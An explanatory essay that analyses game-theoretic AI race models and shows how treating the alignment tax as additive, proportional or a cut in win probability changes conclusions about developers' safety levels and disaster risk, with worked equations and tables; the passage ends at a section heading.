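# How the form of the alignment tax changes the conclusions of AI race models

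## What are an alignment tax and an AI race model?

An AI race model is a small mathematical game in which developers compete to build a powerful AI system first, and each decides how much care to take on the way. Care uses up time, computing power or performance, so a careful developer falls back in the race. What it gives up is the alignment tax, which many authors call the safety tax. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend.)

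The players can be companies or states. Researchers use the models to study what makes a race dangerous, and their answers inform current disputes. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models that proposal as a game between two firms, each choosing at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed.

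### A cost that comes in several shapes

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and having one that is competent. He called the gap a tax, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". A comment under *AI alignment landscape*, the post in which Christiano shared the slides, classes one branch of AI policy as a way to improve our ability to bear this tax. Wiktionary also quotes a 2022 passage in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a training method without a tax, because a tax gives people a reason to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

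In 2017, Yudkowsky proposed in *Aligning adds time* that a careful project needs at least 50 per cent more time than one that cuts every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. This rule combines a proportional tax with a fixed one. If cutting every corner would take two years, the proportional tax applies and the minimum delay is one year. Above four years the fixed tax applies, so a ten-year project and a twenty-year project have the same minimum delay of two years. Yudkowsky argued mainly from ordinary engineering, where strict safety requirements are expensive. NASA, for example, got almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line.

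*Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines the tax to include developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, separates performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. Leike proposes expressing the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing an aligned model needs to match its unaligned counterpart. If the aligned model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. Leike judged the cost of developing the alignment training to be mostly independent of the model's size, which makes it close to a fixed cost.

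Machine-learning papers usually define the alignment tax as the drop in a model's performance after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the drop in scores on general tests, and *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the drop in reasoning ability. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) instead fixes a required level of safety and asks how the burden of reaching it grows with capability. Canale writes the burden as a constant times capability raised to some power. If the power is 0, the burden is the same at every level of capability, and if the power is 1, the burden is a constant percentage of capability.

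These measures compare a model with an untaxed version of itself. A race model needs a slightly different definition, because the relevant comparison in a race is with a rival. Here the alignment tax is how much competitive position a developer gives up to make its system safer, and τ (tau) is the amount given up per unit of safety.

Motor racing can illustrate three forms of alignment tax. Suppose a steel safety cage takes 10 km/h off a car's top speed. This is a fixed tax, because a 200 km/h car loses as much speed as a 100 km/h car. A limiter that removes 10 per cent of top speed is a percentage tax, which takes 20 km/h from the faster car and 10 km/h from the slower one. In the third form, cages don't affect speed, but the organisers draw lots among the drivers who have them and send one in ten home before the start. Each driver with a cage then loses a tenth of their chance of winning,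 so a favourite falls from 50 per cent to 45 and an outsider from 10 per cent to 9.

### Two teams, one winner

In an AI race model, two teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, x, which is the strength of its researchers, computers and ideas before the alignment tax. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). If a team wins, s is the probability that its system causes no disaster, so a team that wins with s = 0.9 brings a one-in-ten chance of disaster. In the simplest versions, a team's score is its capability minus the tax. Either the team with the higher score wins, or the scores set each team's probability of winning.

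*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the alignment tax as a simple subtraction. In its model, a team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if the race ends in disaster, whoever causes it. If the rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, at e = 0.5 the rival's safe victory is worth half as much to it as its own, and at e = 1 that victory is no better than a disaster. They note that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave that case aside.

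More recent models keep most of this structure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence. A safe win is again worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. But a disaster now does harm of size C, which may be larger than anything a state could win.

The common model assumes that only the winner's safety matters, because only the winner's system arrives first. Some models drop this assumption. In the base case of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), every developer may independently cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses. If each of two developers has a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.9 if only the winner can cause one.

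In symbols, let p₁ and p₂ be the two teams' chances of winning, which add up to 1. The first team's expected payoff is

U₁ = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂(1 − e)

The first term is its own safe victory and the second is the rival's. Disasters add nothing. The disaster risk is whatever probability the two safe outcomes leave over:

disaster risk = 1 − p₁s₁ − p₂s₂

Suppose two teams are equally likely to win, with safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6 and enmity of 0.5. The first team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the disaster risk is 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3.

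Cutting the first team's safety from 0.8 to 0.7 would make each victory worth less to the team but also make victory more likely. Its payoff would become 0.7p₁ + 0.3(1 − p₁), or 0.3 + 0.4p₁, which exceeds the old 0.55 only if p₁ is above 0.625. The team therefore gains only if the cut raises its chance of winning from 50 per cent to more than 62.5 per cent. How far the chance rises depends on the alignment tax, which is how much position the team recovers by lowering its safety by 0.1, and on how much a better position improves its chance of winning.

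### Three tools for reading the model

A contest function is the rule that turns developers' scores into probabilities of winning. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers, so a developer with performance 3 against a rival with 1 wins three times in four. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Other rules lie between these two. Some depend on the ratio of the scores and others, like the one Roussel and colleagues use, depend on the difference.

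The rival can cut its safety too, so a modeller needs a way to work out where the race settles. Modellers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. If company is worth 2 to each friend and their favourite shop is worth 1, then when both sit in the first friend's favourite, the first friend gets 3 and the second gets 2. The second friend would get only 1 by leaving for the other shop alone, and the first has no reason to leave either, so this is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, it is also an equilibrium for both to sit in the second friend's favourite.

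An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a race might reach a bad one gradually, with each team cutting its safety slightly in response to the other until neither would gain from cutting further.

A comparative static is the direction in which an equilibrium outcome moves when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose the friends grow fussier about coffee, so that the favourite shop is worth 3 instead of 1. Anyone sitting in a shop that isn't their favourite gets 2 and could get 3 by moving to their favourite. In the only equilibrium, each friend now sits alone in their favourite shop, so the comparative static is that fussier friends spend less time together.

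In AI race models, the parameters include enmity and the size of the leader's lead, and the outcome of most interest is disaster risk. Nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, so the exact risk a model produces means little. A policymaker might still use the model to learn whether risk rises or falls when a parameter changes, for instance to judge whether helping the leader pull further ahead would reduce the risk.

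### The same precaution under three taxes

The motor-racing examples correspond directly to taxes in the model. An additive tax subtracts the same amount from the score of every team that chooses the same safety level. A proportional tax removes a share of a team's capability. A win-probability tax leaves the score unchanged and scales down the team's chance of winning. The table shows the reduction under each tax for a safety level of s = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, calculated from the formulas alone.

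| Tax | Rule | Cost to a team with x = 1 | Cost to a team with x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | score = x − τs | 0.1 (score 0.9) | 0.1 (score 1.9) |
| Proportional | score = x(1 − τs) | 0.1 (score 0.9) | 0.2 (score 1.8) |
| Win-probability | chance of winning × (1 − τs) | a tenth of its chance (score stays 1) | a tenth of its chance (score stays 2) |

The additive and proportional taxes have the same effect on the weaker team only because its capability is 1. Under an additive tax, τ is an amount of capability, while under the other two it is a fraction, so equal values of τ do not generally mean equal burdens. Under the win-probability tax, if both teams choose s = 0.5, each keeps nine tenths of its chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 0.9. The modeller then has to decide how to assign the remaining 0.1.

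The leader's advantage also depends on whether the tax is additive or proportional, even when both teams take identical precautions. Before the tax, the stronger team has an absolute lead of 1 (the difference between the capabilities) and a relative lead of 2 (their ratio). The additive tax leaves the difference between the scores at 1 but raises their ratio to about 2.1. The proportional tax keeps the ratio at 2 but shrinks the difference to 0.9.

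### Why the form might matter

Modellers rarely justify the form of tax they choose. Armstrong and colleagues list several ways to refine their model, such as making information about capability less precise and letting enmity differ between teams, but they don't list replacing the subtraction. Roussel and colleagues write that safety "acts as a tax on capability" and discuss seven limitations and extensions of their game, none of which concerns the shape of that tax.

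Subtracting the alignment tax is a reasonable simplification because it often lets a modeller solve the game by hand. Jensen and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and safety can become harder to achieve as performance rises. They support the performance part with research on how neural networks improve with more computing power, but concede that far less research exists on safety. Because their model is more detailed, they could not find a formula for the equilibrium and had to compute it numerically.

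Other papers model the cost of safety differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts ordinary models of research and development, where safety testing is a fixed cost or a temporary delay, with an AI race in which safety lowers the speed of development. Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) lets the tax vary with the capability of the technology, so it need not remain a constant share of resources.

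The conclusion of a race model sometimes follows directly from its set-up. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), two rival economies each maximise their own capability minus a multiple of the other's, and alignment slows the growth of capability. Both therefore reduce alignment to the lowest workable level. Because neither economy's objective includes a term for disaster, any slowdown, however slight, would have produced the same result.

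The form of the tax can also change the conclusions, though less visibly. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) examines the familiar claim that competitors will undercut any laboratory that pays for expensive safety measures. The claim typically assumes that the laboratory pays for these measures on every action its systems perform. The essay argues that the claim loses most of its force if the laboratory can reserve them for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk.

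That argument is informal, but the same doubt applies to the formal models. When a model implies that a larger lead makes a race safer, or that more enmity makes it more dangerous, the result may come from the rivalry itself or from the modeller's choice to subtract the tax rather than multiply by it. We can test this by changing the form of the tax, keeping the teams and payoffs the same, and checking whether the effect still goes in the same direction.

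## What if safety costs a fixed amount, or an amount that grows with capability?

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes as much care as its absolute lead allows. If the alignment tax is proportional instead of additive, the leader's care depends only on its relative lead. One of the paper's main findings, that a race gets safer as capability becomes more important compared with corner-cutting, then no longer holds.

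### The original race

Armstrong and colleagues published the model in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and again in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*. Its scoring rule is x − s, so τ is 1, and a team that moves from no precautions to complete precautions gives up one unit of capability.

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely. The size of μ determines how much corner-cutting can achieve. If μ is 0.1, a team with no capability can beat the best possible team by setting its safety slightly more than 0.1 lower than that team's. If μ is 10, many capability gaps between teams are larger than 1, and no amount of corner-cutting can close those gaps.

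Armstrong and colleagues solve the race for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The last case, public information, is the simplest one in which the size of the lead affects behaviour, so it makes sense to test it first.

Suppose the leader has capability 1, the laggard has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.2. The laggard can beat that with any safety level below 0.5. If it wins at just under 0.5, its payoff is almost 0.5. If it lets the leader win, it gets only half of the leader's safety level, or 0.4, so it undercuts the leader.

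Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its score rises to 0.4, and the laggard has to choose a safety level below 0.3 to win. Losing is also worth 0.3 to the laggard, so undercutting gains it nothing. The leader has no reason to go below 0.6, because it is already winning and less safety would make its victory worth less.

The same steps work for any numbers. Call the leader's safety s₁ and its absolute lead Δ (delta). The laggard wins only if its own safety is below s₁ − Δ/τ, and it gets (1 − e)s₁ if it loses. Undercutting stops paying when these two amounts are equal:

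s₁ − Δ/τ = (1 − e)s₁

At that point the laggard's safety has come down to (1 − e) times the leader's. Solving for s₁ gives

leader's safety = Δ / (τe), with a maximum of 1

When τ = 1, this is the Δ/e that Armstrong and colleagues report. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's, as in the example, where 0.3 is half of 0.6.

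The laggard never wins this race, but its threat to undercut the leader determines how dangerous the race is. If the laggard's capability were 0.99 instead of 0.7, the leader could stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.02 or less, and a disaster would be almost certain.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that laggards feel this temptation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to what their opponent had done in the previous round, which a single-round model leaves out. The effect of being behind fits either tax, because the laggard takes less care than the leader under both.

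Later modellers have kept the subtraction. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that safety reduces performance linearly. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races at a safety level of 0.85 instead of pausing gains the equivalent of 0.15 units of capability, regardless of its initial capability.

### The race can settle in more than one place

When enmity is below 1, the solution above is not the only equilibrium. A losing team's safety level does not directly affect its own payoff, because its system is never built, so the laggard in the example can choose 0.1 instead of 0.3. The leader must then lower its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead. The laggard now gets 0.2 from losing and could win only with a safety level below 0.1, so neither team gains by changing its choice.

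If the laggard takes no precautions, the leader's safety is 0.3. In general, the leader's safety can settle anywhere from Δ/τ to Δ/(τe), again capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues' solution is the top of that range, so their risk figures describe the safest equilibrium. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, their formula gives a disaster risk of 0.42. By our calculation, the risk is 0.67 if the race always settles at the bottom of the range. This equals the risk at maximum enmity, where the range shrinks to a single point.

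The same problem arises in price wars. Suppose two firms sell identical products and one has lower costs. In the textbook outcome, the lower-cost firm takes the whole market at a price equal to its rival's cost. Lower prices can also be equilibria, because the losing firm can quote a price below its own cost without ever having to sell at it. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, proves that the textbook outcome is the only one left if firms avoid weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

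The argument carries over to the race. Compare a laggard's safety of 0.1 with one of 0.3 in the example:

- If the leader's safety is 0.4 or less, the laggard loses with either choice, and gets the same payoff.
- If the leader's safety is between 0.4 and 0.6, the laggard wins with 0.1 and gets 0.1. With 0.3 it loses and gets at least 0.2.
- If the leader's safety is above 0.6, the laggard wins with either choice, and 0.3 is worth more than 0.1.

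So 0.3 is never worse and sometimes better. The same comparison rules out every level below 0.3. A level of exactly 0.3 is a borderline case, like a price equal to the losing firm's cost in the price war. Kartik deals with that case by letting the losing firm randomise over prices slightly above its cost. Similarly, if the laggard randomises over safety levels slightly above 0.3, the leader stays at 0.6.

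Emery-Xu and colleagues give a second reason to pick this equilibrium. They add luck to the race, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. Because a lagging team might win and face the consequences of its own safety level, it now has a reason to avoid reckless choices. Their race with public information has exactly one equilibrium, which approaches Armstrong and colleagues' solution as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

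Both teams also prefer this equilibrium. The leader's payoff is its own safety, and the laggard's is a fixed share of the leader's safety, so each does best where the leader is safest. Real competitors might not reach it, since a laggard that underestimates its rival's lead might cut its safety. But it is a reasonable basis for comparing taxes, and we use it under both.

### The same steps with a proportional tax

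Some published models contain costs that grow with capability or with the length of the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers complete a number of steps to reach a powerful AI system. Safe developers bear a fixed cost and are slower than unsafe ones by a constant factor. The fixed cost reduces a safe developer's payoff without slowing it down, so only the speed factor is an alignment tax in the sense used here. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, a safe developer is 20 steps behind when its unsafe rival finishes a 60-step race, and 40 steps behind when the rival finishes a 120-step race.

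Jensen and colleagues also work with percentages. In their model, a 1 per cent rise in performance lowers safety by a constant percentage if spending on safety stays the same. If that percentage is 0.5, doubling performance cuts safety by about 29 per cent, whether performance goes from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20.

The proportional tax is simpler than either of these. A team's score is x(1 − τs), and everything else stays as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Let r be the laggard's capability divided by the leader's, so that r = 0.5 means the laggard is half as capable. The laggard wins if

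r(1 − τs₂) > 1 − τs₁

where s₂ is the laggard's safety. The payoffs have not changed, so the laggard again stops undercutting when its safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. If we put s₂ = (1 − e)s₁ into the condition and make the two sides equal, we get our own counterpart to the published formula:

leader's safety = (1 − r) / (τ(1 − (1 − e)r)), with a maximum of 1

The formula depends on the teams' capabilities only through their ratio, r. It is easiest to interpret at maximum enmity, when the laggard takes no precautions and keeps all of its capability. The formula then becomes (1 − r)/τ. If the laggard is 80 per cent as capable as the leader, the leader can give up 20 per cent of its capability for safety before the laggard catches up.

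The table compares the two taxes for e = 1 and τ = 0.8. It shows the leader's safety level, and the disaster risk is one minus that level.

| Capabilities | Absolute lead | Ratio r | Safety, additive tax | Safety, proportional tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.31 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |

In the first row, the two taxes give the same result because the leader's capability is 1. In the second row, both teams have gained one unit of capability. Under the additive tax, the leader's safety level stays the same because its lead is still 0.5. Under the proportional tax, a leader that kept its safety at 0.625 would give up half of its capability and fall to a score of 1, below the laggard's 1.5. It can give up only a quarter without falling behind, which lowers its safety to 0.31 and raises the disaster risk from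 37.5 to 69 per cent.

In the third row, both teams have twice their original capability. Under the additive tax, the leader can now be completely safe and stay ahead, because subtracting the tax of 0.8 leaves it with 1.2, more than the laggard's 1. Under the proportional tax, complete safety would leave it with only 0.4, so its safety stays at 0.625.

Each kind of growth therefore changes the risk under one tax but not the other. To predict how general technical progress affects an AI race, a modeller has to decide whether progress adds to the teams' capabilities or multiplies them, and which tax applies.

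The agreement in the first row also depends on maximum enmity. With e = 0.5 and capabilities of 1 and 0.5, the additive formula gives complete safety, while the proportional one gives 0.83. The laggard now takes some precautions, and under the proportional tax these lower its score by only half as much as they would lower the leader's. It therefore keeps a higher score than it would under the additive tax for the same level of care, and the leader has to be less careful to stay ahead.

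### Does risk fall as capability matters more?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that disaster risk falls as μ rises, whatever the teams know about each other. They explain that teams have less reason to skimp on precautions when skimping brings only a small advantage. When μ is close to 0, so that capability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. They suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

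For two teams with public information, e = 1 and τ = 1, their formula gives the middle column below. The right-hand column is our calculation for the proportional tax.

| μ | Disaster risk, additive tax | Disaster risk, proportional tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Risk in the additive column falls as μ rises because the teams' capabilities are further apart on average. The average gap between two capabilities drawn from 0 to μ is μ/3. At μ = 1, the gap can never exceed 1, so the leader's average safety equals the average gap of one third, and the risk is two thirds. At μ = 4, the average gap is 1.33, which is more than enough for complete safety, and most of the remaining risk comes from close races.

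Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study a proposal for AI firms to pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. They interpret a higher μ to mean that firms will probably have to sacrifice a smaller proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety. This is true of an additive tax. Complete safety subtracts one unit from a firm's score at every μ, while the leader's average capability is two thirds of μ. This unit is one and a half times the leader's average capability at μ = 1, but only three eighths of it at μ = 4.

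A proportional tax removes that advantage, because the sacrifice is the same proportion at every level of capability. Given the leader's capability, the laggard's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and that value, so the ratio r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever μ is.

At maximum enmity, for any τ up to 1, the leader can be completely safe if r is at most 1 − τ, which happens with probability 1 − τ. Otherwise, its safety is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it averages one half. These cases have probability τ, so the disaster risk is τ/2 at every μ.

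This result holds without a uniform distribution or maximum enmity. Multiplying every team's capability by the same number doesn't change the ratios between teams' capabilities, so it cannot change the risk under a proportional tax at any level of enmity. It does change the risk under an additive tax, unless the risk is already zero.

We can also make teams more capable without raising μ, by adding one unit to every team's capability, so that capabilities lie between 1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1. By our calculation, again with e = 1 and τ = 1, the additive risk stays at 0.67, because the gaps between teams are the same. The proportional risk rises from 0.50 to 0.81, because the laggard is always at least half as capable as the leader. Making teams more capable can therefore lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the tax and on how capability increases.

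The practical advice holds up better under a proportional tax than the result about μ does. In the additive model, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to τ, so doubling μ has the same effect as halving τ. Armstrong and colleagues set τ to 1, which only fixes the unit of capability, so their μ reflects both the spread of capabilities and how little capability developers give up for safety. Under a proportional tax, the risk is τ/2, which falls as τ falls but doesn't depend on μ. An approach that offers little return to risk-taking has a low τ, so it would still make the race safer.

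Armstrong and colleagues make the lessons of the 2016 version conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. The result about μ no longer holds after a change that adds no complexity to the model. Whether the change makes the model more realistic depends on how safety costs behave in practice and on how a unit of capability is defined.

### The form depends on the scale

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If we take the logarithm of a team's score under the proportional tax, we get

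ln(x(1 − τs)) = ln x + ln(1 − τs)

The second term is negative, so it subtracts an amount that depends on the team's safety but not on its capability. The proportional tax is therefore additive on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms does not change the winner, because the higher score always has the higher logarithm.

In the earlier table, the logarithms of 1 and 0.5 differ by 0.69, as do those of 2 and 1, so the leader's safety under the proportional tax is the same in both cases. The logarithms of 2 and 1.5 differ by only 0.29, so the leader can maintain less safety. The leader still trades its absolute lead for safety, but that lead is now a difference between logarithms.

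Taking logarithms turns the proportional tax into an additive one that doesn't depend on capability, but it still differs from Armstrong and colleagues' tax, which rises linearly with safety. With τ = 0.8, their tax subtracts 0.4 from a team's score for the first half of the precautions and another 0.4 for the second half. The proportional tax subtracts 0.51 from the logarithm of the score for the first half and 1.10 for the second. With τ = 1, the amount subtracted from the logarithm grows without limit as a team approaches complete safety, because a completely safe team has a score of 0.

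*Safety tax functions* uses the same device in a graph. Cotton-Barratt plots the investment needed for safety against the investment in capability, and a constant safety tax means a constant ratio between the two. When both axes are logarithmic, each constant tax is a diagonal line, and changing the tax rate shifts the line by the same distance at every level of capability.

AI capability has no natural unit that would settle which scale is right. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into an index whose scale it describes as arbitrary. The index is linear in the sense that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly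 matched a doubling of this time horizon.

Two models that are 10 points apart on this index might have time horizons of one hour and four hours. If safety training lowers each model's score by 5 points, the tax is additive on the index. But losing 5 points halves a model's time horizon, so the first model loses half an hour and the second loses two hours, which makes the tax proportional when measured in hours.

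Two researchers, one measuring the tax in points and the other in hours, could therefore disagree about its form without disagreeing about any fact. To choose between the forms, a modeller has to say which measure of capability decides the race. If the team with the highest score always wins, either measure works, as long as the modeller uses it for both capability and the tax. If luck also affects who wins, the modeller also has to choose a scale for the rule that converts scores into chances of winning.

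The scale also explains why μ stopped mattering. Multiplying capabilities by 4 widens the gaps between them but leaves the gaps between their logarithms unchanged. If instead the logarithm of each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, a higher μ does increase the ratios between capabilities. Under the proportional tax, with e = 1 and τ = 1, we calculate that disaster risk falls from 0.74 at μ = 1 to 0.57 at μ = 2 and 0.38 at μ = 4.

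Armstrong and colleagues' finding thus holds under both taxes, but in a narrower form. A race gets safer when the teams' capabilities spread out on a scale where safety reduces them all by the same amount. If safety takes a fixed number of hours off every model's time horizon, the gaps between the horizons, measured in hours, have to grow. If it halves every horizon, the race gets safer only when the ratios between them grow.

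## What if safety multiplies the chance of winning?

Let p be a team's chance of winning when no team takes safety precautions. Under a win-probability tax, choosing safety level s reduces that chance to p(1 − τs). How much care the team takes also depends on who, if anyone, gets the chance it gives up, which the formula doesn't specify. If nobody gets it, each team can ignore its rival when choosing its safety level. If the rival gets it, a larger lead can make the race more dangerous.

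In the motor-racing example, suppose the lot falls on the driver who would have won. The organisers could either cancel the race or let the runner-up win. A driver who can't stand the runner-up would accept a cage more readily if the race would be cancelled, although the cage takes away a tenth of the driver's own chance of winning either way.

Economists call a contest exhaustive if someone always gets the prize. *Contests with draws* (Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak, 2019) compares exhaustive contests with contests that can end in a draw. In a draw, every player gets a draw-prize worth at most as much as a win. If an AI race can end without a winner, a model with a win-probability tax must also specify what the players get when nobody wins.

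### If nobody gets the lost chance

Let v be the value to each team of a race without a winner. If v = 0.5, a team finds a world without the new system halfway between a disaster and its own safe victory. The first team's expected payoff is

U₁ = p₁(1 − τs₁)s₁ + p₂(1 − τs₂)s₂(1 − e) + vτ(p₁s₁ + p₂s₂)

The first two terms are the two safe victories, and the third is the race without a winner. The team controls only s₁, and the parts of the payoff that contain it are

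p₁(s₁ − τs₁² + vτs₁)

This is largest when 1 + vτ − 2τs₁ = 0, which gives our own result:

best safety = (1 + vτ) / (2τ), with a maximum of 1

With τ = 1 and v = 0, the best safety level is 0.5. Raising it to 0.6 would make a win safer but less likely, and the team's chance of a safe win would fall from 0.25p to 0.24p. With v = 0.5, the best level rises to 0.75, because it is now less bad if nobody wins.

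The formula contains neither team's chance of winning, so the lead has no effect. A favourite gives up more of a chance of winning for each unit of safety than an outsider, but its safety also matters more often, and the two effects cancel. Enmity and the rival's safety don't affect the choice because a team's caution doesn't make its rival any more likely to win. Each team has one best choice whatever the other does, so there is no strategic race.

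The disaster risk is the probability that a team wins and its system then fails, so a race without a winner doesn't count as a disaster. When both teams choose the same safety level s, the risk is (1 − τs)(1 − s). With τ = 1 and v = 0, half of all races have no winner, a quarter end in a safe victory and a quarter end in disaster. With v = 0.5, the disaster risk falls to about 6 per cent, but three quarters of races have no winner.

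If τ is 0.5 or less, both teams choose complete safety at any v. Under the additive tax with τ = 0.2 and maximum enmity, a leader only 0.01 ahead must cut its safety level to 0.05 to avoid falling behind. Part of this difference comes from the role of luck. A small cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory when the higher score always wins, but it changes the chance of winning only slightly when luck helps decide the winner, as it does in this model.

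The lead can still affect the risk if the teams face different taxes. With v = 0, a leader with τ = 0.5 chooses complete safety and a laggard with τ = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. Only the laggard can then cause a disaster, so a larger lead lowers the risk even though neither team changes its behaviour.

The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result in a simpler game. Two sides each build superintelligence or pause. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one builds, it wins. If neither builds, nothing happens. So when the other side pauses, a side that also pauses gives up its chance of winning without handing it to a rival. Whether a mutual pause is stable depends on the probability of doom and on how bad doom is compared with winning. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent probability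 of doom is enough to make the pause stable. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't matter, nor does each side's chance of winning when both build. These correspond to enmity and the lead, which also drop out of our formula.

In the essay's game, however, a side that pauses while the other builds loses the race. Mutual building is therefore also stable, even when both sides would prefer a mutual pause.

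Research on contests offers a parallel to the role of v. In Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's basic model, the draw-prize does not affect effort in a symmetric equilibrium, because evenly matched players draw equally often however hard they try. In an older family of contests, draws become rarer as players try harder, and Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak calculate that a higher draw-prize then reduces effort. *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (Blavatskyy, 2010) supplied a set of axioms for this family. The AI race without a winner follows this second pattern. Racing less hard makes an empty outcome more likely, so teams race less hard when they value that outcome more.

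### If the rival gets the lost chance

Now suppose that whatever chance a team gives up goes to its rival. The first team wins with probability

p₁(1 − τs₁) + p₂τs₂

The first part is what remains of its own chance, and the second is what it receives from the rival. Its payoff is

U₁ = s₁[p₁(1 − τs₁) + p₂τs₂] + (1 − e)s₂[p₂(1 − τs₂) + p₁τs₁]

We find the best safety level by setting the derivative with respect to s₁ to zero:

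p₁ − 2τp₁s₁ + τp₂s₂ + (1 − e)τp₁s₂ = 0

Because p₂ = 1 − p₁, the last two terms add up to τs₂(1 − ep₁). Solving for s₁ gives, again as our own result,

best safety = 1/(2τ) + s₂(1 − ep₁)/(2p₁), with a maximum of 1

A team's choice of safety again depends on the lead, enmity and the rival's safety. A more careful rival makes a team more careful, and more enmity makes it less careful unless it has already chosen maximum safety.

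When τ = 1 and e = 1, two evenly matched teams both choose complete safety, so the disaster risk is zero. Each team gives its entire chance of winning to the other, which leaves both at 50 per cent. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, it would win 55 per cent of the time, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 0.5 to 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495.

The table shows what happens as one team pulls ahead. The laggard chooses complete safety in every row.

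| Leader's chance before the tax | Leader's safety | Leader's chance after the tax | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

A larger lead makes this race less safe because the tax on each team is proportional to its own original chance of winning. A leader that starts with an 80 per cent chance loses 8 percentage points for every 0.1 of safety. If it chose complete safety, its only chance of winning would be the 20 per cent it receives from the laggard. It does better with a safety level of 0.625, where it wins half the time.

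The laggard already wins half the time because the leader takes precautions. Cutting its own safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by only 2 percentage points and make every win less safe, so it does best by being careful.

This is the opposite of the additive race, where the laggard takes less care than the leader and a narrow lead is the most dangerous. It also differs from how laggards behaved in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where unsafe development helped them catch up. Under a multiplicative tax, a laggard that cuts safety can recover only a share of its own small chance of winning.

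The complete transfer also implies, oddly, that the laggard's precautions can make it lose when it would otherwise have come first, but never when it takes over from the leader. That might be reasonable if the laggard already has a finished system, but it is harder to defend if the laggard still has to complete the same careful work that stopped the leader.

### Published races in which the rival benefits

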